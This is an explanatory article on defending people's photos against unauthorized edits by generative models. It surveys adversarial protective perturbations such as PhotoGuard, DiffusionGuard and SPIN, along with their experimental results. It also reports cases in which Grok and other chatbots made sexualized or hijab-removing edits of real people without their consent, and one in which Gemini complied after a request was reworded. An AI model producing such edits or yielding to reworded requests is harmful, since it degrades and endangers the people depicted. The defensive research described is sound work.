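# Protecting people's photos from unauthorized editing by generative models

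## How AI tools edit a photo, and where an edit can be stopped

Unauthorized photo editing means changing a picture of a person without that person's consent. Doing this in a darkroom, and later in Photoshop, took skill and time. With a generative AI model, a user needs only the photo and a sentence describing the change to get a realistic result in seconds. In this field, an *editor* is a generative model, or a service built on one, that changes an existing image as a user asks. Technical defenses against editors include small changes to a photo's pixels, refusals by the editing service, hidden watermarks, and signed records of where a photo came from. Disputes go to court when these defenses fail.

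On New Year's Eve 2025, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on X of herself in a red dress, in bed with her black cat. The next day, strangers asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside X, to edit the photo to show her in a bikini. Grok did so, though Yukari had assumed it would refuse, and nearly naked pictures of her spread across the site. When she protested publicly, copycats asked for more explicit ones. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) reports her account and many similar cases.

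*Nudification* is the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear naked or nearly so. It is the best-known abuse of AI editors, but an edit can also do harm when everyone in the picture is fully dressed. Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted an image of a real Muslim woman crossing a street, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Nobody has established what software made it. The Guardian then tested several chatbots on an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab on request, and Google's Gemini did so after the request was reworded, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges both kinds of harm in a lawsuit, saying that X users had Grok put her in lingerie and remove her hijab, all from one photo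 she had posted. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes her claims, which remain unproven.

Other edits put a person into a scene that never happened. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture that showed the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest in Minnesota. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reported that the homeland security secretary's account had posted the same image with a neutral expression on Levy Armstrong's face, and that she never appears to cry in her husband's video of the arrest, which is more than seven minutes long. The FBI's December 2025 warning, *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims*, describes criminals who take someone's photo from social media, alter it to look like proof of a kidnapping and send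 it to the family with a ransom demand. The warning covers altered photos in general and does not single out AI.

### Inside the editor

Most research on protecting photos deals with editing by latent diffusion models. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) focused on them in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* because all the popular open-source diffusion models of the time were of this type. These models edit a photo in four stages.

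An encoder E first compresses the photo x into a *latent* z₀ = E(x), a much smaller grid of numbers that holds the content of the picture. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used model of this type, a 512-by-512-pixel photo has about 786,000 color values, and its latent has about 16,000 numbers.

The editor then adds random noise to the latent, step by step, using the rule zₜ₊₁ = aₜzₜ + bₜηₜ, where ηₜ is fresh random noise, aₜ sets how much of the old signal stays, and bₜ sets how much noise comes in. After enough steps, only noise remains. For an edit, the editor usually stops earlier, so the latent still holds the photo's layout.

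The denoising network then generates the new content. Its developers trained it on many images with noise added, teaching it to predict the noise at each step. The training minimized the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction, ‖η − η_θ(zₜ₊₁, t)‖², averaged over images and steps. To make an edit, the network removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean latent is left. A separate text encoder turns the user's request into numbers that feed into the network at every step, so the resulting picture fits both what remains of the photo and what the user typed.

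Finally, a decoder turns the finished latent z̃ back into pixels, x̃ = D(z̃). Everything from the photo that reaches the denoising network has passed through the encoder, so the encoder is an obvious target for anyone who wants the edit to fail.

One way to edit a photo is whole-image editing, in which the model regenerates the entire picture based on a text prompt. In an example from Salman and colleagues, a white cow on a beach becomes a black cow on a similar beach. The model can change any part of the picture, so a face may end up different from the original.

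*Inpainting* adds a mask, which marks the parts of the photo the model may change. Another example from Salman and colleagues starts with a photo of two men watching tennis. The mask keeps only their heads unchanged, the text describes a wedding, and the model generates the suits and the setting. This tool is more threatening to the person in the photo because their face stays recognizable while the model makes up the body and the place.

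In instruction editing, the user writes a command, such as "change the color of the coat," and doesn't draw a mask. Developers train these models on examples that each contain an original picture, a written instruction and the picture that should result. From these, the model learns which parts of a picture a command concerns. In common designs, the denoising network receives the encoded photo, without added noise, as an extra input at every step. The strangers who replied to Yukari's post were using instruction editing, so they didn't need to know anything about masks or models.

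Editing a single photo with an existing model is different from training a model on someone's pictures. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveys defenses against both. In the training case, the abuser collects pictures of a person, or works by an artist, and adjusts a model until it can produce new images of that person or in that style from text alone. DreamBooth, one method for this, needs only a few images. Tools such as Glaze, which aims to keep models from imitating an artist's style, are designed to defend against training. They have to work on a model whose parameters change as it learns from the protected pictures. A good result for Glaze is therefore weak evidence that a portrait will resist editing, and vice versa. The two areas of research are easy to mix up because they share techniques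 and vocabulary.

### Newer editors, hosted and downloaded

Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses a U-Net as its denoising network, which processes an image at several scales. Many newer editors, including FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, both from 2025, instead use a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The transformer divides the latent into patches and processes them together with the words of the request, so each patch can use information from any word and any other patch. These two editors also have their own encoders, so a defense calculated against one particular model may not work on them.

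Commercial services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok build image editing into a general chatbot. The service reads the photo and the conversation, interprets loosely worded requests and can refuse in plain language. The image generator may not be a diffusion model. OpenAI described the one it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Companies publish few details of such systems, so outside researchers often can't tell which stages a photo passes through.

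Who runs the editor matters at least as much for protection as how it works. A hosted editor runs on a company's own computers, so the company can see each request, refuse it, mark the result and close the user's account. Any rule change applies to everyone at once. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it without the maker's supervision. The maker cannot recall the copies, and users can remove built-in filters.

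Some websites fall in between, because they distribute open-weight models but also let visitors run many of them in a browser. Hugging Face is the largest. *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* (Puri, 2026) reports on an investigation by the group AI Forensics into the misuse of image-editing models there. Someone could still supervise the editing tool on such a site, though perhaps not the company that built the model.

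Nobody supervises edits made with an open model, but access to its parameters lets defenders calculate a protective change to a photo far more precisely. Researchers call this the white-box setting. Defenders usually can't see inside the model behind a hosted service, which is called the black-box setting, but the service's owner could refuse to make an edit.

### Adversarial examples

The protective change exploits a weakness that researchers first studied in image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes a model make a mistake. A classifier that correctly labels a photo of a dog may label the altered photo a toaster. Random noise of the same strength rarely does this, so the change has to be calculated. The standard approach is to search for the perturbation δ that minimizes L(f(x + δ), y), where x is the original image, f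 is the model, y is the wrong answer that the attacker wants and L measures how far the model's output is from y. The *perturbation budget*, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε, which researchers often set at 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, calculates which direction of change in each pixel would lower L, takes a small step that way, trims any change that exceeds the budget and repeats.

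With image editors, the person who "attacks" the model is the one protecting the photo. They add a *protective perturbation*, a small change to the pixels meant to make the edit fail. PhotoGuard, by Salman and colleagues, is an early example. Papers in this area often call adding the perturbation "immunization", although it can't guarantee protection.

### What the usual scores measure

Researchers test a perturbation by giving an editor the same request for the protected and unprotected versions of a photo. The result for the unprotected photo is called the *clean edit*, and the more the other result differs from it, the better the protection scores. Three measures of this difference are common.

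- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares two images pixel by pixel and gives their closeness in decibels, with higher values for closer images.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from the two images, and lower values mean that they look more alike.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two whole sets of images through the statistics of such features, and lower values mean more similar sets.

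Researchers also use PSNR and LPIPS to check that the protected photo still looks like the original, and for this check a closer match is better. Whether a given score is good therefore depends on which column of a results table it appears in.

None of these scores measures harm to a person. Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits and included a control in which they added random noise to the photos. The noise did not protect the photos, since the edits came out almost identical to edits of the clean photos, but the control's FID was still about 83, compared with 131 and 168 for their two real methods. An FID well above zero therefore does not prove protection, at least on a set this small, where FID tends to be high anyway.

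The other reason is that an output can be far from the clean edit and still be more or less what the user asked for. In the wedding picture, the model still produced two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws, after the simpler of the two methods was applied. With a nudified portrait, a defense might score very well because the body is distorted, yet the image could still humiliate the person if the face is recognizable. Yukari told Reuters that she felt "shame for a body that is not even mine", a harm that comparing pixels can't measure. A more useful test would check whether the person is still recognizable and whether the harmful change is there.

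### Five places to act

People can intervene at five points in the process that turns a photo into a harmful edit. Some measures prevent the edit, others only help people detect it, and the last ones determine who is held responsible for it.

Before posting a photo, its owner can add a protective perturbation to try to prevent edits. The owner can also embed a *watermark*, a hidden signal in the pixels that a matching detector can read later, or attach *Content Credentials*, signed records of an image's origin and edits. Watermarks and Content Credentials don't prevent editing, but they help others recognize the result. Before posting is the only stage at which people can act without any company's cooperation, but they must control the photo, and often they don't. The woman in Odoul's image, for example, was in a picture that someone else had posted. Tools applied today also can't protect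 the copies of old photos that are already online.

The company that runs the editing service can refuse the request. A refusal protects every photo, including those whose owners have never heard of perturbations, but only on that service and only if the service recognizes the request as harmful. A nudity filter, for example, would not catch an edit that makes someone appear to cry or shows their hair uncovered.

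The company can also inspect the finished picture and prevent the edit from reaching the user by withholding it. If it instead releases the picture with an embedded watermark, the watermark can only help people detect the edit later.

Once an edited picture circulates, platforms, journalists and the people depicted have to deal with it. In the Levy Armstrong case, The Intercept (2026) reported that a Google watermarking system initially flagged the White House picture. The unaltered version and the family's video were also available for comparison. Together these were strong evidence of a fake, but an official account had already shown the picture to the public. Detection helps even less with nudified images, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing them. Everybody who watched strangers type requests under Yukari's photo knew that the results were false. Victims need such images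 removed, but Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that when she reported the images of her, X at first hid them from her but not from other users.

After an edit has done harm, the victim can sue. KQED reported on four plaintiffs suing xAI under pseudonyms. One, a woman from South Carolina, posted a fully clothed photo on January 2 and found Grok's altered version in public the next day, according to court filings. Courts move more slowly than that, but a lawsuit can also seek to prevent future edits. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, brought a claim against xAI in June 2026 under data protection and privacy law, then asked for an order barring Grok from generating sexualized images of her without her consent, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). If a court grants such an order, liability for past edits would give xAI a reason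 to prevent new ones. Her case has an identifiable defendant because xAI both built and ran the editor. When a stranger makes a similar picture at home with a downloaded model, the victim may have trouble finding anyone to sue.

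## Changing a photo's pixels to disrupt an editor

A lawsuit can only follow the harm, but a photo's owner can act earlier by adding a protective perturbation, a change to the pixels meant to disrupt an editing model, before posting the photo. Salman and colleagues at MIT presented one such method, PhotoGuard, in 2023. Later methods followed its approach, and researchers still compare new protections with it.

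Diffusion models had made realistic fakes easy to produce, and Salman and colleagues wanted to make them difficult again. They never claimed that they could rule out malicious editing, and they point out that a determined person can still use Photoshop or build a fake from scratch.

### Two targets inside the editor

PhotoGuard has two versions, the *encoder attack* and the *diffusion attack*. The defender runs either one on a copy of the editing model before the photo goes online.

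The encoder attack aims at the editor's first stage, the encoder. The defender picks a target latent, such as the one the encoder produces for a plain gray image, and looks for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimize ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The squared term measures how far the perturbed photo's latent is from the target, and the condition after it is the perturbation budget. If the search succeeds, a person still sees the photo, but the denoising network receives a latent that is close to a gray square's and retains little of the real picture.

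The encoder attack doesn't affect the user's request, which enters the editor separately through the text encoder. This is why the editor still put the two tennis spectators in wedding suits.

The diffusion attack aims at the finished picture. With f standing for the whole editor, from encoder to decoder, the defender solves:

minimize ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x_target is an image, again gray or perhaps random noise. Because f includes the text request, the perturbation has to cancel the request's effect as well as hide the photo's content. In the wedding example, no suits appeared.

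The drawback is that f also depends on things the defender can't know in advance, including the abuser's prompt. *MIRAGE* (2026), a later paper on protecting photos from commercial editors, criticizes PhotoGuard for requiring both the model's parameters and the abuser's prompt. The criticism about the prompt applies to the diffusion attack but not to the encoder attack, whose formula contains no prompt. A defender who has the encoder can therefore calculate the perturbation without guessing the edit.

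### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can simply write down the solution to either problem, so PhotoGuard searches for one with projected gradient descent. The search starts from δ = 0 and repeats a single update:

δ ← clip(δ − k · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

L is the squared distance to the target. Its gradient ∇L has one entry for each pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower L, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves by the same small step k in whichever direction lowers L. Clipping then limits the total change in each pixel value to ε. The computer recalculates the gradient for the altered photo and repeats the update.

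Programmers should use this standard form. The pseudocode in the PhotoGuard paper instead subtracts the accumulated δ from the already altered photo at every step. Following it literally, with the paper's step size, could exceed the budget by the fourth step.

For example, a made-up encoder multiplies three pixel values by the weights 3, −2 and 1 and adds the results. For a photo with pixel values 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60, the output is 1.50 − 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.30. The defender wants an output of 0.9 and can change each pixel by at most 16/255, or about 0.063.

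The output is too high, so the defender should lower the pixels with positive weights and raise the pixel with the negative weight. The gradient of the squared distance leads to the same changes. It equals 2 × 0.40 × (3, −2, 1), or (2.4, −1.6, 0.8), and its signs are +, − and +. The first update lowers the first and third pixels by the step size of 2/255 and raises the second by the same amount, which brings the output down to about 1.25. After eight updates, every pixel has reached its limit. The values are now about 0.437, 0.463 and 0.537, and the output is about 0.92. Clipping would undo any further updates, so the output can't reach the target of 0.9 within these limits.

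The third pixel moved as far as the first, although its weight is only a third as large. The budget limits each pixel separately, so stopping any pixel short of its limit would reduce the effect. For a linear model, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, a result derived in lecture notes from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). Here, that is 0.063 × 6, or about 0.38.

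### Why random noise doesn't work

If the defender flipped a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each of the three pixels by the full 0.063, the coins would produce the right combination one time in eight. The other combinations would shift the output less or in the wrong direction, and the average shift across all eight would be zero.

A calculated perturbation's advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixels. Let n be the number of pixel values and m the average absolute weight. If every change of size ε pushes the output in the same direction, the total shift is ε·m·n, which grows in proportion to n. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this sum in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain how many tiny changes can have a large effect. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. Their variances add, so the typical shift is ε·√(w₁²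 + w₂² + … + wₙ²), which grows only with √n. A 512-by-512-pixel photo has 786,432 color values. If all the weights were equally large, the calculated perturbation would shift the output about 887 times as far as typical random noise that changes each value by the same amount.

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed in an experiment that random noise rarely changes an image in the harmful direction. Calculated changes gave a classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 89.4%. Training the classifier on images with random changes of the same size reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training it on calculated changes reduced it to 17.9%.

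A real encoder isn't linear, and it outputs about 16,000 numbers, while the toy encoder outputs one. A pixel change that moves one of those numbers toward the target may move another away, so the real advantage over noise is smaller than 887 to one. Because the encoder isn't linear, the best direction also changes as the pixels change, which is why the method takes many small steps.

A search of this kind could get stuck in a poor solution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested for this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different perturbations of almost equal strength. They concluded that other methods relying only on gradients would probably not do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images. Aleksander Mądry later co-authored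 PhotoGuard, which uses the same search. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls the search arguably the most widely used attack of its type.

### The PhotoGuard experiment

Salman and colleagues tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a budget of 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and 200 steps. The results below compare the two attacks with the random-noise control on the 60 edits.

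| Change to the photo | FID from clean edits | PSNR against clean edits |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.6 | 19.2 ± 4.0 dB |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 14.9 ± 2.8 dB |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 13.6 ± 2.2 dB |

A higher FID and a lower PSNR mean a bigger departure from the clean edit. Based on PSNR, the squared pixel difference was roughly 2.7 times as large with the encoder attack as with noise, and about 3.7 times as large with the diffusion attack. Salman and colleagues calculated nine other similarity measures, and the three methods ranked in the same order on all of them. The ± figures show how much the edits varied, and the ranges for the two attacks overlap heavily, so the diffusion attack may do no better than the encoder attack on a given photo.

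They also used CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image fits a text, to compare the edited pictures with the prompts. The fit was worse after the diffusion attack, as expected if the perturbation interferes with the editor's ability to follow the prompt.

The choice of random seeds affects what these numbers show. A diffusion model starts from random noise set by a seed, so the same request can give a good picture with one seed and a bad one with another. For each photo, Salman and colleagues first looked for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the clean version, then used the same seed on the protected version. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the perturbation, and the noise control used the same seeds, so the selection can't explain why it had so much less effect. But an abuser would choose among edits of the protected photo, and the experiment doesn't show how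 often someone who tries 20 or 50 times would get at least one convincing picture.

The test was also easy because the defender and the abuser used the same model. Researchers call the model a defender uses to calculate the perturbation the *surrogate model*. In practice, it may differ from the abuser's model, which may make the perturbation less effective.

The experiment also didn't measure whether people in the edited pictures were still recognizable. In inpainting, a perturbation can spoil the body and background that the model generates around a face, but it can't remove the face if the mask keeps it out of the edit. The prompts put men in restaurants, jails and airplanes, and none of the published examples shows nudification.

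### The price of the diffusion attack

To calculate a gradient, the computer works backward through every operation that led from the pixels to the result, a process called backpropagation. The encoder attack requires one pass back through the encoder. The diffusion attack requires going back through the decoder, every denoising step and the encoder, while keeping the intermediate results in memory. Salman and colleagues' edits used 100 denoising steps, and the full calculation did not fit in the 40 GB of memory on their largest graphics processor, so they backpropagated through only a few steps. Their diffusion attack therefore approximates the formula, though it was still the stronger of the two attacks in their test.

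Video makes the problem worse. *Immune2V* (2026) compares its video protection with PhotoGuard, but PhotoGuard's diffusion attack on a 17-frame clip didn't fit in memory, so the comparison used a version reduced to a single frame and 10 denoising steps.

The diffusion attack's extra computation probably adds little protection. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, reran both attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5, this time with 500 images. The PSNR against clean edits was practically the same, at 14.75 dB for the encoder attack and 14.71 dB for the diffusion attack. The encoder attack did slightly better by LPIPS. It took 8 seconds per image and 6.5 GB of memory on a graphics processor, compared with 212 seconds and 30.8 GB for the diffusion attack. On an ordinary processor, the encoder attack took about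 5 minutes and the diffusion attack about 45. Only the encoder attack would be practical for protecting a vacation album on a laptop.

The two experiments' results could both be correct, because their setups differed. Lee and colleagues used 100 search steps, while Salman and colleagues used 200, and Lee and colleagues tested whole-image editing. Salman and colleagues' published examples of the diffusion attack are all inpainting, where the text alone determines much of the new content, so an attack that also cancels the text's effect may help more there. Lee and colleagues were promoting a method that competes with PhotoGuard, but that gave them no obvious reason to favor one version of PhotoGuard over the other.

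Another explanation is that the encoder is the weakest part of the editor. Peng and colleagues describe experiments from *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) that attacked the denoising network by perturbing the latent directly, bypassing the encoder. This had little effect, even when larger perturbations were allowed. If this explanation is right, much of the diffusion attack's success may come from the damage it does to the encoder's output, and attacking the encoder alone would get most of the benefit with less computation.

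Both attacks also degrade the photo's appearance. Later measurements cast doubt on Salman and colleagues' choice of 16/255 as a budget that the eye would not notice. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, photos had a PSNR of 28.7 dB against the originals after the encoder attack and 27.8 dB after the diffusion attack. A PSNR of 28.7 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 9/255 in each color value. *DIA* (2025), which compares several protections at a slightly smaller budget of 0.05, describes a uniform pattern like scales across PhotoGuard's images. Such a pattern is easier to spot on smooth skin or a clear sky than on grass, so it is hard to hide in a portrait.

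### Related methods against training

Three other methods from 2023 often appear next to PhotoGuard in results tables. They were designed mainly to stop people from training a model on someone's pictures, so their objectives differ from PhotoGuard's.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, proposed AdvDM to protect painters. It has no target image. It looks for the perturbation that makes the denoising network's own training loss as large as possible:

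maximize the average of ‖η − η_θ(zₜ₊₁, t)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The latent zₜ₊₁ comes from the perturbed picture after noise η is added, and the average is over many noise samples and noise levels. At each search step, AdvDM draws one sample and changes the pixels in the direction that makes the network's prediction worse. It aims to produce a picture that the model doesn't recognize as a real image and can't learn from. The main test was against textual inversion, a training method that teaches a model a new "word" for a subject or style without changing the model's parameters. With 100 airplane photos and a budget of 8/255, AdvDM raised the FID between the training pictures and the generated ones from 54 to 186. For editing, Liang and colleagues showed a few sample images but gave no scores.

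AdvDM's success is better established than the explanation for it. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* reports that *minimizing* the loss that AdvDM maximizes also protects pictures, with less visible changes. Apparently, a picture that is unusually easy for the network to denoise can disrupt it too.

Mist, by Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combines AdvDM's loss with an encoder attack:

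maximize w · (AdvDM's loss) − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here y is a target image and w sets the balance between the two terms. The combination makes sense because DreamBooth, which needs only a few photos of a person to train a model, changes the denoising network but usually not the encoder, so the encoder term still works afterward. Against DreamBooth, the combination at its default weight gave an FID of 445, compared with 393 for the encoder term alone, 376 for AdvDM's loss alone and 274 without protection. Against textual inversion, though, the same default weight did worse than either term alone.

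Liang and Wu also found that the target image matters a great deal. With the encoder term alone, a black target gave an FID of 326 and a photo of a building gave 498. PhotoGuard's gray target may be a poor choice, although this experiment tested training on Van Gogh paintings, not editing portraits. As with AdvDM, the only evidence that Mist works against editing is sample images.

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, took on the harder problem of protecting a person's face from DreamBooth itself. PhotoGuard can treat the editor as fixed, but here the abuser's model changes as it learns from the protected photos. The objective therefore has two levels:

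maximize L(θ*, x), where θ* = the parameters that result from training on x + δ

L is the denoising loss on the person's real photos. The defender can't solve this exactly, because every change to δ would require training a new model. Anti-DreamBooth approximates the solution by repeating three steps. It trains a temporary copy of the surrogate model on clean photos of the person, uses the copy to update the perturbations, and then trains the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photos. The surrogate is thus trained in roughly the same way as the abuser's model will be. According to *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), training the surrogate takes about a minute per person on a recent graphics card, in addition to the time for each photo.

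Le and colleagues tested the method on 50 people from the VGGFace2 photo collection, with four protected photos each. A face detector found no face in 63% of the images the abuser's model generated, up from 7% without protection. The faces it did find scored 0.33 for similarity to the real person on a 0-to-1 scale, down from 0.63. On another collection, CelebA-HQ, the detector found no face in only 31% of the images, up from 10%.

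Those results assume that the abuser has no unprotected photos of the person. When two of the four training photos were unprotected, the failure rate fell from 63% to 29%. With three unprotected photos it was 8%, almost the same as with no defense. This is a serious weakness, because most adults already have unprotected photos online. Unprotected photos don't make a PhotoGuard-protected photo easier to edit, but the abuser can edit one of them instead.

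### The limits that PhotoGuard's authors stated

Salman and colleagues acknowledged that cropping, rotating or filtering a protected photo may destroy the perturbation's effect. So may *purification*, which means processing a photo to weaken or erase the perturbation while keeping the picture. They expected earlier research on robust adversarial examples to help with these problems but did not test any such improvement.

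The other limit is that a perturbation that works on today's editor may fail on the next one. A defender can calculate protection against existing models, but the photo may stay online for many years, and an abuser can wait for a better editor. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that no perturbation will transfer perfectly to other models. They conclude that technical methods alone can't solve this problem and that the companies making the models would have to support the protection.

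*Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, is less careful. It says that the encoder attack makes any manipulation "nearly impossible", which the paper's own wedding picture contradicts. The article later says that PhotoGuard is "not a panacea" and quotes Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who was not an author of the paper. Tramèr found the use of attacks for protection compelling, but called it "a hard open problem" to design protections that hold up against motivated people with newer models.

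## Making the perturbation survive unknown edits, resizing and new models

In PhotoGuard's experiment, the defender knew the editing model in advance, and nobody altered the photo between protecting it and editing it. Someone who posts a portrait doesn't know what edit an abuser will ask for, which parts of the picture it will keep, what size the image will be by then or which model the abuser will use. They also can't recalculate the perturbation in a copy that a stranger has already saved.

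Later methods mostly build this uncertainty into the search. At each step, the computer draws a random set of conditions and changes the pixels in the direction that would protect the photo under them:

maximize the average of L(x + δ, c) over random conditions c, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here c might be a mask, a crop or an image size, and L measures how badly the edit goes wrong. When c is a change to the photo itself, such as blurring or shrinking, researchers call this method *expectation over transformation*. Because the same budget has to cover more conditions, the perturbation is usually weaker under any one set of them than a perturbation made only for that set.

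Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from tests that their own developers designed and ran, often with their own versions of the competing methods.

### An unknown mask

Inpainting discards the part of the photo that it replaces, along with any perturbation there. An abuser who keeps only a tightly outlined face therefore removes some of the protection. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the owner and the abuser agree on what matters in a portrait, usually the face, but outline it differently.

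DiffusionGuard starts with one outline from automatic segmentation software. At each step of the search for a perturbation, it shifts the points along the outline by random distances, smooths the result and keeps the new shape inside the old one, so the perturbation has to work for many slightly smaller versions of the same region.

DiffusionGuard also has a new target. An ordinary diffusion model begins with coarse shapes and fills in details later, but Choi and colleagues noticed that inpainting models produce a detailed face at the very first denoising step. This is probably because the model receives the kept part of the photo as an extra input and learned during training to copy it. DiffusionGuard therefore attacks only that first step:

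maximize ‖η_θ(z_T, T, M, x + δ)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

z_T is the random noise from which the edit starts, M is the mask and η_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. The search makes this prediction as large as possible, so the edit goes wrong from the start. Each search step needs one pass through the denoising network, and the prompt stays blank, so the owner doesn't have to guess it.

Choi and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion Inpainting with 42 pictures, 32 of them celebrity portraits. Each picture had five masks, only one of which was used in the search, and ten prompts that put the person in places such as a hospital or a gym. The scores below measure how well the change in the picture matches the change described in the prompt, so lower scores mean better protection. All methods had a budget of 16/255.

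| Protection | Mask used in the search | Four new masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 24.3 |
| AdvDM | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| PhotoGuard | 21.2 | 23.3 |
| DiffusionGuard | 19.0 | 21.8 |

PhotoGuard lost over two-thirds of its effect with new masks, and DiffusionGuard lost more than half. Varying the mask during the search for a perturbation helps, but unfamiliar mask shapes are still a serious problem.

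A large difference from the clean edit is weak evidence that the protection worked, as AdvDM's result shows. With the new masks, edits of AdvDM-protected photos differed from the clean edits almost as much as DiffusionGuard's did (PSNR of 13.4 and 13.2 dB), but they matched the prompts as well as edits of unprotected photos did.

Choi and colleagues pasted the original face back over the editor's output, as an abuser could, so a failed edit still shows the person's face, as in PhotoGuard's test. The perturbation often leaves a hard edge around the head, which makes the picture less believable.

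### An unknown instruction

EditShield, by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *EditShield*, is an encoder attack, so it doesn't depend on the user's words. Unlike PhotoGuard's encoder attack, it has no target and just pushes the photo's latent as far as possible from where it was:

maximize the average of ‖E(f(x + δ)) − E(x)‖² over random f, minus β‖δ‖²

f is a blur, a small rotation or a crop, and the last term discourages visible changes. The averaging over f prepares the perturbation for careless handling of the photo, not for different instructions.

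Chen and colleagues tested EditShield on InstructPix2Pix, an early instruction editor, and on a further-trained version of it, using 3,000 pictures and a perturbation budget of only 4/255. Edits were less faithful on photos protected by EditShield than on photos protected by PhotoGuard. The effect was strongest for instructions that added or replaced an object. Rewording an instruction made little difference, as expected, since the method ignores the wording. Removing the averaging weakened protection, but only slightly when nobody had altered the photo. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EditShield has limitations against online editing platforms.

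Damage to the latent doesn't always reach the finished picture, because later denoising can repair some of it. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack avoids this problem by aiming at the finished picture, but it is slow and needs a particular prompt. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, found a cheaper way to aim at the result. Partway through an edit, the latent is a mixture of picture and noise in known proportions, z_t = a·z₀ + b·η. The network estimates the noise, so simple algebra gives the picture that it is heading toward:

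ẑ₀ = (z_t − b·η_θ) / a

SPIN begins an edit with one instruction and stops early. It then adds four different samples of random noise to get four nearby states, and makes a rough forecast of the finished edit from each, skipping all the remaining denoising steps. It changes the photo's pixels to move the average forecast away from the clean edit. The four states represent different ways the edit could continue, so a perturbation that disrupts all of them should depend less on the instruction used to find it.

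Gu and colleagues tested SPIN on 500 pictures with a budget of 8/255 and two editors, InstructPix2Pix and a version of Stable Diffusion 3. They edited each picture with the instruction used in the search and with five unrelated ones. Two AI models judged an edit a failure if it didn't follow the instruction or looked badly degraded. With the search instructions, 90% of the edits failed on Stable Diffusion 3 and 94% on InstructPix2Pix. With the unrelated ones, 85% and 91% failed, compared with 64% and 81% for PhotoGuard's diffusion attack.

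Editing models fail on some unprotected photos, so protection may not have caused every failed edit. The new instructions also seem to have been easier to disrupt. PhotoGuard's encoder attack doesn't use the instruction, yet the share of failed edits on Stable Diffusion 3 rose from 58% with the original instructions to 67% with the new ones. SPIN's drop of five percentage points may therefore understate how much it depends on the instruction. By PSNR, the squared difference between edits of SPIN-protected photos and edits of unprotected ones fell by almost half when the instruction changed.

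The forecast seems to matter more than the four states. With new instructions on Stable Diffusion 3, edits of SPIN-protected photos had a PSNR of 14.0 dB against the clean edits, compared with 14.6 dB for a version with a single state. The extra states helped more on InstructPix2Pix, where the PSNR was 14.1 dB with four states and 15.5 dB with one.

### Compression and resizing

A photo can lose its protection without anyone trying to remove it. Websites compress uploads to save space, and editors shrink large photos before working on them.

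JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number that gives its strength. JPEG divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, with larger steps for fine patterns because people barely notice them. If a coefficient is 37 and the step is 10, JPEG stores 4, which the viewer's software turns back into 40. If a perturbation had raised the coefficient to 41, JPEG would still store 4 and the perturbation would be lost.

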